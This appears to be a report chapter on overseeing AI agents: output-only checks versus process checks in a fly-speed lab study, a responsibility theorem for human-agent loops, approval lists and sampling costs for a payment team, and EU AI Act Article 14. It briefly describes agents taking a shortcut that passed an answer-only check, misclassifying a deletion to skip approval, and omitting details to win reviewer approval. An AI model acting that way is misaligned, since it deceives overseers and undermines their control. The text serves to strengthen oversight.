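Checking only the answer is quicker but can mislead. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing coding agents. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those speeds, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer was within the allowed margin. The researchers found the mistake only when they checked how the agent had reached its answer.

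A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a researcher at the same laboratory checked work in progress by plotting the positions of both. If the lines didn't alternate, something had already gone wrong. The check took a few seconds and didn't require reading the log.

The shop has an equivalent, because no order should have two successful charges unless the shop has refunded one. A program can check every order against the banks' statements, so it could find a double charge that happens once a day. A reviewer with 200 samples would probably take months to find it. But such a check catches only the fault it looks for. In the fly study, an error that shifted every label by one video frame could still leave a plausible plot.

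Passi and Singh call setting conditions before the work starts "steering". It requires deciding how much to specify, as with the payment team's instruction. In one small trial at the laboratory, an agent did slightly worse with a short prompt than with a detailed one, but the detailed prompt cost more to run. Better agents won't entirely solve the problem of oversight, because people become complacent when a system almost always works.

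These observations show how oversight fails but not how often, because they come mainly from one laboratory. The laboratory's tasks also had known answers, unlike most ordinary work. Passi and Singh's main recommendation is still convincing. They want the companies that deploy agents to decide who may stop them, withdraw their access or order a rerun, and to give those people enough time and training. Otherwise the named overseer may become the "liability sponge" that Fink worries about.

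### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a proof that in some groups of people and agents, nobody can properly bear all the responsibility for a result. They draw each group as a network, with arrows from each member to those they influence. A mixed loop is a path of arrows that returns to its start and includes at least one person and one AI agent. In the payment team, for example, a programmer agent might send a change to a tester agent, which reports to a human reviewer, who sends comments back to the programmer agent.

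The theorem depends on two measures of an agent's autonomy, each between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the share of its actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the share of the uncertainty about its beliefs that remains once one knows the supervisor's beliefs. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the two for each agent in a mixed loop and take the lowest result, written here as A.

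They then set four requirements for dividing responsibility:

1. Only members that influenced the outcome may have a share.
2. A member's share can't exceed the probability it could have given the outcome in advance, knowing its own action.
3. At least one member must have more than a trivial share.
4. The shares must add up to 1.

Members of a loop react to one another, so each has to predict the others in order to predict the result. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − A. If the loop has n members and nobody outside it influenced the outcome, all the shares together come to at most n × (1 − A). They can't add up to 1 if

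n × (1 − A) < 1, which means A > 1 − 1/n

This threshold is the accountability horizon. For a loop of three, it is about 0.67. If A is 0.7, the shares add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so at least 10% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. More audits can't close the gap unless they also make the agents less autonomous. The theorem doesn't apply if there is no mixed loop, no matter how autonomous the agents are.

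Even the paper's examples with loops fall below the horizon. A hospital system and a group of trading agents, both with loops of three, have A values of 0.175 and 0.621 respectively. The trading group crosses the horizon only after the researchers make its agents more autonomous. The researchers also tested 3,000 randomly generated groups, which confirmed that the formula behaves as expected but provided no evidence about real systems.

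The second requirement is too strict. Suppose a driver who reads messages at the wheel has a 1% chance of causing a crash, and then causes one. Under this requirement, the driver could bear at most 1% of the responsibility, even though no AI agent or loop is involved. Courts generally ask whether a harm was foreseeable, not whether it was likely. Because the requirement would excuse this driver almost entirely, it shouldn't be used to decide whether anyone can be responsible for a group of agents.

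The limit of 1 − A is also wrong for outcomes that are likely even when the agent chooses at random. Suppose an agent with an A of 0.9 picks at random from ten ways of retrying a payment, nine of which would annoy the customer. The reviewer can predict annoyance with 90% confidence without knowing which one the agent will choose, but the theorem puts the limit at 10%.

For an overseer who sets conditions, the most serious problem with the theorem is its assumption that nobody outside the loop influenced the outcome. The shop's manager may be outside the loop, but he or she chose the models, wrote their instructions and set the $200 limit on refunds, which all affect what happens in it. Under the theorem's definitions, the manager would still get no share of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that their result no longer holds if responsibility requires only that the group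 as a whole caused the outcome, and that courts can hold several parties jointly liable for one harm.

The theorem is therefore a poor reason to stop naming a responsible person. It is more useful for drawing attention to loops, because a reviewer's habits can influence what the agents do. If a reviewer more readily approves changes that come with short explanations, agents that remember this may start leaving things out. The shop can't simply remove such loops, though, since every correction is feedback from a person to an agent.

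### Keeping approval for a few actions

A mixed scheme requires a person's approval for irreversible or high-impact actions and relies on monitoring for the rest. Passi and Singh include approval before consequential actions among the limits users can set. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it promised that the agent would ask permission before such actions.

The protection depends on who decides which actions are consequential. For the payment team, the list could include deleting payment records, refunding more than $200 and releasing new retry code. The payment system should recognise these actions itself, because an agent that classifies a deletion as routine cleanup may not ask first. The system also has to add up related actions, so that five refunds of $180 to one customer count as one $900 refund.

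Suppose 24 actions a day need approval at ten minutes each, and a reviewer also samples 60 ordinary actions at two minutes each:

24 × 10 + 60 × 2 = 360 minutes

One person can do this in six hours, while approving everything would take 56 people at the same daily limit. The samples add up to 300 in a five-day week, just above the 299 needed to find a fault that affects 1% of actions. If the approval list grew to 240 actions a day, the shop would need seven people, and approval fatigue would probably set in. The shop can check for fatigue by planting a few requests that a careful reviewer should refuse. It can also plant faults among the ordinary samples to measure how many the reviewers catch, and use the result to work out how much larger the sample has to be.

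The shop should also decide in advance what to do when a check finds something:

| What the shop finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| One confirmed double charge | Stops all retries, then investigates |
| Six or more faults in a week's 300 samples | Checks several hundred more actions before changing anything |
| A model, prompt or permission that nobody approved | Restores the old version and reruns the tests |
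| A new rule in the agents' notes | Has a manager adopt it or forbid it in writing |

A double charge justifies stopping the agents before investigating, because each further one harms a customer and the bank's statement leaves little doubt that it happened. Six faults in a sample may be bad luck, so it makes sense to investigate first, as the good factory leaders did. Stopping agents unnecessarily does less harm than interfering with a human team, since agents don't resent it, but customers still have to wait. Where monitoring triggers automatic fines, as in the simulated market described earlier, someone also has to check that the fines are correcting the fault.

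### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) explains that overseers should be able to understand what the system can and can't do. The European Commission's *Article 14* page adds that they must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stop the system so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state".

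None of this requires a person to approve every output, though the law does keep approval for one high-impact use. Under paragraph 5 of *Article 14*, at least two competent people must separately confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. That requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

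Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as those in Annex I. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared.

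A team that maintains checkout software probably falls outside the high-risk category, but one that decides which customers may buy on credit could fall within it. Even a shop with no legal duty should know how to stop its agents safely. If it cuts off all 50 at once, one may have charged a customer without recording the payment, and another may charge that customer again after the restart. A safe stop has to block new charges, settle or cancel open ones and preserve the logs. The shop can practise this with test orders, and whoever would have to authorise a real stop should take part.
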